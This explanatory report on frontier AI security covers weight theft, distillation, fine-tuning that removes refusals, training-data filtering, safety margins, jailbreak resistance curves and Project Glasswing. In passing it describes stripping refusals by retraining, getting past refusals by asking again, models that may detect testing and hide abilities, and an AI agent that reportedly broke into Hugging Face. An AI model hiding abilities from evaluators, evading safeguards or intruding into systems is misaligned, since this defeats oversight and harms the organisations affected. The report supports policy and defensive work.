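Developers publish few details of their security, since attackers would read them too. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic seems to promise somewhat less protection against insiders than SL3 requires. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the protections it had once planned for more capable models might be "outright impossible" without collective action. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND levels for particular capabilities, but that isn't evidence that the company has reached them.

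In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. No company had said so publicly. If the guess is still roughly right, the weights of most frontier models are exposed to standard operations by leading states, which RAND thinks can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

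RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in early 2024. These leaks matter little now because anyone can legally download far better models.

In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, discovered in October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first reported that nobody had accessed customers' models. Later that month, attackers used a breach at one of its cloud suppliers to get into its development machines. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that Fireworks AI confirmed on 10 November that the attackers had reached some customers' data and incomplete model weights. The incident appears to be connected with criminals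 who resell access to AI models, so the weights were probably not the main target. Incomplete weights are also much less useful than a full set. Still, the attackers got in through a supplier, and a developer's security level is little indication of how secure the companies hosting its models are.

Confirmed thefts of model weights seem to be rare, but this is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

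Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a large scale. The copy is usually imperfect, but it lacks the original developer's classifiers and monitoring. A later RAND report adds that research know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An SL5 data centre would do little to prevent distillation or the spread of know-how.

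### What developers can build into the weights

Refusals are the easiest protection to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of an older OpenAI model's refusals for less than a dollar. They also found that retraining on ordinary, harmless material weakened refusals a little, so people can damage this safeguard without meaning to.

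Researchers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. In 2024 Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two of these defences and found that small changes to the retraining could defeat them. The creators had used a fixed set of tests, which made the defences look stronger than they were, as had also happened with jailbreaks.

With some recent open-weight models, an attacker wouldn't need to retrain anything. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused when AISI tested it, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

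Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should give longer-lasting protection, because there is less for retraining to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons before training a fairly small model. The filtered model resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the best existing defences could withstand, and its other abilities did not suffer. But it could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't already have the material, and Anthropic's weapons threshold is mainly about these people.

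A developer can also test a model's worst-case capabilities before releasing it. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

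OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail and measured what was left, which is the closest that AI developers have come to the method of the European stress tests. But the result can go out of date as people find ways to get more out of the model, and if the estimate turns out to be too low, the developer can't withdraw the model.

### What filtering did for Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 from July, in October 2026 and released its weights in early November. Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among its practice tasks, and removed both for the open release.

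Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. This reversed only about a sixth of the 57 percentage points that the extra training had added to the model's success rate.

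The small effect fits what Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, whose skill at building exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer can't filter those out and still sell a good coding model. Dangerous biology depends more on specific facts, which are easier to leave out, so this may be why the biology experiment worked so much better. Moonshot also filtered late, starting from a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Someone with enough security data could presumably train some of the missing ability back in.

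Moonshot filtered because it believed an open model shouldn't advance what AI can do in hacking. It says K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is a real principle, and publishing the scores with and without filtering was useful, but the limit is relative to closed models. If they become twice as dangerous, the rule allows an open model to become almost twice as dangerous a few months later. Moonshot could follow the rule and still release a model that most people would want kept closed.

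### The case for releasing weights

A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change. The permanence that worries security officials is an advantage to such companies. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because of a US government order, customers lost access overnight. No developer could have withdrawn a model they had downloaded. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires access to weights.

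Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let people check old code that rarely gets a security review. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that an agent running an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that GLM-5.2 helped to contain it. The incident shows that open models have helped defenders in practice, but one case can't show that defenders gain more than attackers do.

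Another argument is that releasing a model adds risk only to the extent that it can do things existing open models can't. By that measure, K3.1 Pro added little hacking risk, since DeepSeek's model scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Even the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have been less than five points ahead. This is a fair way to judge a single release, and withholding the model would have kept very little from attackers.

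This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it, because each release is only slightly worse than the one before and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Moonshot's own models went from 33% to 81% in about three months. A series of releases that each look harmless can therefore take open models past a level that nobody would have accepted in one step, and none of the releases can be reversed.

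*Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open release where developers can manage the risks, combined with public investment in detecting and responding to misuse. This is sensible for most models, because most abilities aren't dangerous enough to justify losing the benefits of open release. It is much harder to apply to a model near a catastrophic threshold, because the developer has to judge the risks correctly before release.

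### How long does one company's threshold matter?

If open models soon match closed ones, a safeguard at one company only delays public access to a dangerous ability. Estimates of that delay depend on the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. Epoch AI compares the two groups on an overall index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

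| Source | What it measured | How far open models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, two models from 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
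| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. But AISI used its own hacking tasks and still found a fairly short lag, so inflated scores are probably not the only reason the lag looks short. Around four to eight months seems a reasonable guess for most abilities, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at under a year.

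Average scores can hide a large gap between models in one skill. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that open models were already so useful for hacking that restricting access to the best closed ones made little difference. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the leading open model, Kimi K3, the following month, with less clear-cut results. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control through none of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so through about 20. Kimi K3 therefore still lacked the most worrying skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview three months after that model was announced.

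But the same assessment gives Risky Business some support. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Only closed models had completed the attack before. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to banks or governments. The later K3.1 Pro is much better at exploiting software flaws, but Moonshot measured this on a different test, so the scores don't show how far the gap to the best closed models has narrowed.

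Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the same simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly matched.

If a developer keeps a dangerous ability behind perfect safeguards and an open model gains the same ability five months later, the safeguards have delayed public access by five months. For hacking, that delay can help a great deal, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic's Project Glasswing attempted this. But an organisation that needs eight months to repair its systems would still be exposed for three. For biological weapons, a five-month delay helps much less, because new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could take years.

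One company's threshold is therefore most useful as a warning that others will soon reach the same point. It would protect people for longer if the developers of open models also adopted an absolute limit, at least for biology, where filtering seems to work better and a head start helps less. If the weights were stolen, others could have the same capability almost immediately, and defenders might not know about the theft.

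## How could the margin to failure be measured for AI?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, already calls for developers of the most capable AI models to keep a safety margin. It doesn't specify a size, so each developer chooses an "appropriate" margin and explains it to the regulator. Nuclear engineers express a plant's margin as extra load, time or layers of protection. AI developers could adapt these measures, although the results would be much less precise than a height in metres.

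### Margins already in writing

Developers who sign the EU code divide each risk into measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Their margin has to allow for the chance that the model will improve after testing, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that people will get round its safeguards or switch them off. Developers also forecast when they will first have a model in a higher tier, as a range of dates or as probabilities.

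Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, had more precise rules that relied on "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. A new model with four times the effective compute of an old one does as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have if trained with four times the computing power.

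*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a third set of figures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's illustrative sketch of one includes a buffer for later improvements, and the developer has to write a new safety case once the buffer runs out.

| Margin | What it protects against | Is it quantified? |
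| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code: safety margin | Later improvements, inadequate tests, weakened safeguards | No |
| EU code: forecast of the next tier | Reaching the tier unprepared | Yes, by each developer |
| Anthropic, 2025: early checkpoint for AI research | Reaching the threshold before better security is ready | Partly: the checkpoint was a wide range of 2–8 hour programming tasks, at no stated distance from the threshold |
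| Anthropic, 2025: full re-test after growth | Gains from training between tests | Yes: fourfold growth in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2025: full re-test after time | Better ways of using a model | Yes: six months |
| Buhl and colleagues: buffer | Gains after release | Yes: a year of better tools and prompts, plus further training with over 10% of the original computing power |

One advantage of the fourfold rule over a fixed timetable was that tests became more frequent when progress sped up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example Anthropic uses, it grows fourfold in about seven and a half months. If progress doubles in speed, that takes under four months, so the tests come twice as often. The Anthropic policy now in force has no such rule. Besides the regular Risk Reports, it requires an extra analysis when the company releases a "significantly more capable" model,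 but it gives no figure for "significantly".

Dropping the rule was a loss, but perhaps not a large one. Anthropic had called effective compute an open research question, and a model can improve modestly overall but much more in a single dangerous skill, as Mythos Preview did. With a jump like that, a model could also pass both an early checkpoint and the threshold above it between two rounds of tests.

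Researchers outside the companies have also asked for margins, mostly without proposing sizes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" because estimates of risk are uncertain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The scores cover the companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a limit it's hard to say when a margin is big enough.

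The three measures and the stress test below adapt nuclear methods and are not published proposals. Their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named organisation.

### Capability: how long until the threshold?

A model's capability lead time is the time until the developer expects to reach a threshold. The margin is this lead time minus the time needed to get stronger safeguards working, just as a nuclear plant's useful margin is its coping time minus the time needed to connect a pump.

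If a threshold is 8 months away and the safeguards take 3 months, the margin is 5 months. A jump worth 7 months of progress would leave only 1 month before the threshold, so the safeguards would arrive 2 months late. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was about that far ahead of its trend.

A developer also needs time to notice the change, and progress may be faster than the forecast assumed. For a developer that starts preparing only after a test shows the need, a simple formula covers all of this:

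lead time needed = jump + pace × (time between tests + preparation time)

The pace is 1 if progress matches the forecast and 2 if it is twice as fast. With tests every 3 months and 3 months of preparation, the lead time needed is:

| | Progress at the forecast pace | Progress at twice that pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No jump | 6 months | 12 months |
| Seven-month jump | 13 months | 19 months |

An 8-month lead is enough only if there is no jump and no acceleration. By the same formula, cutting the preparation time from 3 months to 1 reduces the lead needed by 2 months at the forecast pace and by 4 months at twice that pace, so being able to act quickly helps more when progress is fast.

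The forecast is uncertain, and a cautious developer would plan for the early end of the range. Suppose the best estimate is 8 months and the forecast has a logarithmic spread of 0.6, the same kind of spread that engineers use for a plant's strength. The chance of reaching the threshold within about 3 months is then 5%. A developer that plans for this case has no margin, even though its best estimate gives it 5 months.

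The EU code comes closest to requiring this measure, since it already calls for a forecast. It doesn't call for developers to compare the forecast with the time their safeguards will take, but this would be a small addition. METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the code, has a section for the forecast timelines.

Anthropic's recent disclosures show why a numerical margin would help. Zinner notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, then declared in November 2026 that it had. The warning was real, but "imminently" could mean a week or several months, so readers couldn't compare it with the time needed to improve security. According to Eadicicco, Anthropic paused general releases later that month to let safety measures keep up. A pause gives more time to prepare safeguards against public misuse, but it does much less about risks from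 models that staff already use internally.

### Safeguards: how much effort breaks them?

In a fragility curve for a safeguard, the load could be an attacker's effort, measured in hours, and failure could mean that the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. The curve would then show what share of attackers succeed within 10 hours, 20 hours and so on.

Suppose half of expert attackers succeed within 40 hours. This median shows little about how many succeed much sooner, which depends on how much attackers differ from one another. The table uses a log-normal curve, as engineers do for earthquakes, with either a small or a large spread.

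| Expert hours spent | Chance of success, spread of 0.5 | Chance of success, spread of 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | almost zero | 1% |
| 12 | about 1% | 11% |
| 20 | 8% | 24% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 92% | 76% |

1% of attackers succeed within about 12 hours of effort with the smaller spread and within about 4 hours with the larger one. A developer that reported only the median would describe both safeguards as equally strong, although the luckiest or most skilled attackers could break one of them in about a third of the time.

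For a popular model, even the 1% point is probably too lenient. If 500 people attack independently and the developer wants less than a 5% chance that any of them succeeds, each person's chance has to stay below about 0.01%. On these curves, an attacker reaches that chance after about 6 hours with the smaller spread and 1 hour with the larger one. These times depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because no realistic test would include enough attackers to check it at such low probabilities.

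To plot how the chance of a jailbreak changes with the time spent attacking, developers would need to record how long each attacker spent, including those who gave up. They usually publish less than this. For one set of classifiers, Anthropic announced a total, "1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak". If every hour of attack were equally likely to succeed, that total would show with 95% confidence that successes come less often than about once in 570 hours. But an attacker's fiftieth hour builds on the first forty-nine, so the hours aren't equally likely to succeed. Records of individual attackers are informative even when they fail, because someone who stops after 30 hours without success still shows that some people would need more than 30 hours to break the safeguard.

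A developer would need separate curves for beginners, experts and automated systems, because an hour of effort isn't comparable across them. It could measure automated attacks by cost or number of requests instead. Anthropic's 2026 comparison of automated attacks with bug bounties on the same biological-weapons classifiers contains some of the data needed.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that a model that reaches a certain level of capability must have safeguards of matching strength. The curve could supply the measure of control. A company might require a 1% point of at least 10 expert hours for its present model and 100 for one that passes the next threshold. In the example above, the safeguard with the smaller spread would meet the 10-hour requirement and the other would fail it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required attack testing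 but set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark. According to the policy, any pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly the company could respond to a jailbreak.

That explanation is reasonable, because the curve covers only the search for a method, not its use once it is public.

### Response: can anyone act in time?

The third measure of the margin is the time from a safeguard's failure until it is too late to prevent serious harm, minus the time needed to notice the failure and act on it. This margin can be negative.

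| Failure | Too late after | Time to notice | Time to act | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public jailbreak for hacking, fixed by training a new classifier | 10 days | 2 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| The same jailbreak, contained by blocking the whole topic | 10 days | 2 days | 1 hour | about 8 days |
| Public jailbreak for weapon instructions, contained by blocking the whole topic | 1 hour | 2 days | 1 hour | about 2 days too late |
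| Stolen weights | 1 day | 60 days | The developer can't recover the copy | none |

The first two rows suggest that a crude measure can be more useful than a good one if it is faster. The third shows why a response margin has to specify who is responding. The developer is too late once a user has complete instructions, but building a weapon takes much longer, so the police or health authorities might still have time.

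Anthropic's 2025 policy made the same comparison without giving any times. For its stricter safeguards, the company had to show that it would find and fix a jailbreak "promptly enough" to stop it from meaningfully helping an attacker cause a catastrophe.

The European Commission's code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. They leave out the time to notice, which may be the longest part, so a company could meet every deadline and still have a negative response margin.

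This is probably the easiest of the three measures to estimate well. A company can plant a known jailbreak without telling the staff who monitor for misuse, and time how long they take to find and block it. The time until harm is much harder to estimate, but for many failures a rough figure would be enough to show whether the margin is positive.

### What would a stress test for AI look like?

An AI version of the European stress tests could start from the developer's safety case and have five steps:

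1. **List the safeguards** that the argument relies on for each threshold, including the security of the weights and the capability tests themselves.
2. **Remove them in turn**, however unlikely the loss, and then in combinations that one event could cause. For each case, say what protection is left, how long staff would take to notice and how long they would take to restore the safeguard.
3. **Raise the attacker's skill in steps**, from a beginner to a skilled individual to an expert team with automated tools.
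4. **Raise the model's ability in steps**, to allow for better tools, missed elicitation or a jump in the next model.
5. **Report where the argument fails**, whether it weakens gradually or collapses in one step, and what change would move that point further away.

The result could be a table like this one, where each cell gives the most capable attacker against whom the safety argument still holds.

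| Safeguard assumed lost | Present model | Six months more capable | Twelve months more capable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Expert team | Expert team | Skilled individual |
| Account monitoring | Expert team | Skilled individual | Beginner |
| Classifiers | Skilled individual | Nobody | Nobody |
| Weight security | Beginner | Nobody | Nobody |

Without monitoring, this imaginary company loses one level of protection at each step. Without classifiers, it can stop a skilled individual now but nobody after six months of progress. Testing only the present model would not have revealed this cliff edge. The company might respond by adding a safeguard that works differently from its classifiers, or by delaying its next model.

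The EU code already requires parts of this. Developers must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully brought out. They must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their argument for releasing the model would no longer hold. This is the closest the code comes to requiring a search for cliff edges, but a developer could leave out a scenario as too rare to be "reasonably foreseeable", as many European countries did with larger floods. It would be better to set the steps in advance and require an answer for each, even if the answer is that the company doesn't know.

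Someone outside the company would have to check the answers, as regulators and peer reviewers did in Europe. Under the code, developers give the EU's AI Office their reports with almost no redactions. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers could plausibly cover a request for a stress test, though the code doesn't mention one.

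Critics say that safety cases create false confidence because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and note that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. A stress test could reduce the problem a little, because the developer has to look for the point where its argument fails. But it can't fix an argument that leaves out an important danger. If a company doesn't consider cyberattacks at all, removing its safeguards one by one will not reveal how much its model helps hackers.

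The test also needs a definition of failure. Buhl and colleagues' sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million a year or more. Nobody can currently estimate such a small probability for an AI model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider AI risk estimates still highly unreliable. They recommend using an acceptable level of risk to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. A stress test could follow the same approach and define failure as the point at which a stated step in the safety argument no longer holds.

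### What could make the measurements wrong?

**There is no agreed scale of capability.** Engineers can compare a 5 m flood with a 6 m wall, but there is no equivalent unit for a model's skill at biology. Koessler and colleagues think the computing power used in training is useful only as a first filter. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them", but find no set that everyone accepts.

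One threshold in their survey comes close to having a useful unit. The AI company Magic counts a model as dangerous if it makes finding new software flaws, or breaking critical infrastructure, at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker, and a developer can track progress towards a figure like that. Suppose its current model cuts the cost by a factor of 3, and its model from six months earlier cut it by a factor of 2. If the factor kept growing by half every six months, it would reach 10 in about 18 months. Other dangers would need other units, so a developer would have several estimates of the time left and should act on the shortest.

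When a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, its score no longer shows how far its ability extends. The safest assumption is then that there is no lead time until someone builds a harder test. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it activated ASL-3. This approach becomes burdensome when many tests reach their limit at once, because it requires strong safeguards for models that may not need them.

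**Data are scarce.** If ten experts attack a safeguard and their results have a median of 40 hours and a spread of 1.0, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true median is above about 24 hours. With 100 experts, that lower bound rises to about 34 hours. Testing with that many experts is expensive, and nobody can observe the rare catastrophes that matter most.

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this problem. These break a danger into linked parts and give each part a probability that depends on the others. For phishing, the parts might include how convincing a message is, whether a filter stops it and whether the recipient believes it. Analysts can combine test results with other evidence and update the network as they learn more. This has the advantage of making their assumptions visible, but the result will still be a guess if the network is built on guesses.

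As Anthropic's automated attacker Anvil showed, a better tool can quickly make a measured curve out of date. If a new tool makes every attack ten times faster, the median falls from 40 hours to 4, and the 1% point falls from 12 hours to 1.2. The developer should therefore date each curve, describe the attackers, and measure again when better attack methods appear. Even an up-to-date curve covers only known methods, so it is best read as an upper limit on the safeguard's strength.

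**Developers supply the assumptions.** A company can lengthen its stated lead time by forecasting slower progress or promising to prepare faster. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and margin requirements would similarly give them a reason to produce high margin estimates. The EU code partly addresses this by listing the accuracy of similar past assessments among the uncertainties that a margin should cover. If a company's past forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of two, its next margin should allow for at least that much error.

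**Models may detect that they are being tested.** Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment. More testing reduces random error, but it doesn't help if a model hides the same ability every time. The measured lead time would then be too long, and its stated uncertainty wouldn't account for this error.

This is why the stress test's list of safeguards includes the capability tests. The developer would assume that these tests had missed a dangerous ability and ask what else would reveal it, how soon, and which protections would already be in place. A company that keeps some of its stronger safeguards running regardless of test results would at least still have those protections.

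## What could be prepared for the case in which AI safeguards fail?

After Fukushima, American nuclear plants bought portable pumps and generators under FLEX without predicting which disaster would require them. AI developers and governments could plan the same way by assuming that a safeguard has already failed and asking what would still limit the harm. The answer depends mostly on whether the developer still controls the model.

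### While the developer still runs the model

A developer that has kept its model's weights private can respond to a safeguard failure in several ways, but the faster responses tend to be either very narrow or very disruptive.

| Response | Time needed once staff know of the problem | Who loses service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend an account | Minutes | One user, who may come back under another name |
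| Block a whole topic | Hours | Everyone with legitimate work on that topic |
| Train a new classifier | Two to three weeks for Fable 5 | Users whose harmless requests resemble the attack |
| Limit the model to vetted users | Two weeks for the first group to regain Mythos 5 | Everyone else |
| Withdraw the model | Same day | All users |

The first two times are rough estimates, and the others come from Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

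Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which lets its staff investigate jailbreaks after they happen but reduces customers' privacy. The company also promised a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. But its example of such a jailbreak is one that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, and a good plan would start well before that point.

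The June withdrawal was the closest so far to a full test. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the company announced that evening that it was removing both models. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. Its other models kept running, so most customers had an alternative.

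Security teams had more to lose from the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which was a tool for finding software flaws before attackers did. Withdrawing it therefore also interrupted a coping measure. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. A developer planning for withdrawal should decide in advance which defenders will keep access, and to which model.

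Agreed criteria would help too. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had itself proposed, two days before the order, that governments should have legal power to block dangerous models. In June it complained that the process was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

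Since October, Anthropic has had more options between full access and none. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers for vetted security professionals. In a test of 50 cyberattack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped every task for ordinary users and 46 for users in the Defense tier. They stopped none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. In an emergency, Anthropic could move customers down a tier instead of cutting them off. But a stolen Red Team login would be nearly as useful to a hacker as an unguarded copy of the model until somebody noticed.

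### When the weights are gone

Nobody can take back stolen or released weights, so the remaining measures are up to people outside the company. These measures are worth having even if no theft ever happens, because they also help after a jailbreak or when a rival releases an equally capable open model.

The main preparation against hacking is to fix software before attackers exploit it. Organisations can also require a second proof of identity at login, switch off features they don't need and keep detailed logs. These additional steps don't depend on any particular fix arriving in time.

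Biological weapons need different defences. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This could stop someone who has complete instructions but not the material. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a buyer can go to one that doesn't or split an order among several. Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening tools missed many of them. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

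If screening fails, the remaining defense is public health, which means detecting an outbreak early and then providing tests, protective equipment, treatments and vaccines. None of these measures depends on knowing whether the attacker used AI. The capacity to carry them out takes years to build, so a warning that a dangerous model will be widely available in six months would come too late for most of it.

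### Project Glasswing's head start

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to strengthen outside defences before a dangerous ability spreads. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix its flaws.

The launch partners, listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups on top of usage credits. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic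 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for similar access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The head start was therefore going to be short, and its value depends on how much software people fix before it ends.

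The partners found flaws quickly. In the first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. By October, it put their total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws of all severities, based on a survey of some partners. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot check this estimate.

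It's much harder to say how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. The clearest success is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

### How many open-source flaws have people fixed?

Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this work. The May totals of reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, and the percentages are calculated from them.

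| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of possible flaws | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Critics often quote the early patch rate of under 1%. Schneier, a security researcher, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they couldn't see. The figure is accurate but a little unfair to the maintainers. Most of the possible flaws were still waiting for a person to check them, and the maintainers couldn't fix flaws that nobody had told them about.

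The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is the better measure, and it isn't good either. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most reports were still within the customary 90 days before publication, but that no longer explains the gap. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those flaws. The number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At the average rate of fixes since May, fixing them all would take nearly four years.

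That calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because some reports are false alarms, some flaws hardly matter, and Anthropic probably misses fixes that maintainers make quietly. But it also counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, even if people haven't installed it.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes, with 15 added between early September and early November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a patch has appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report.

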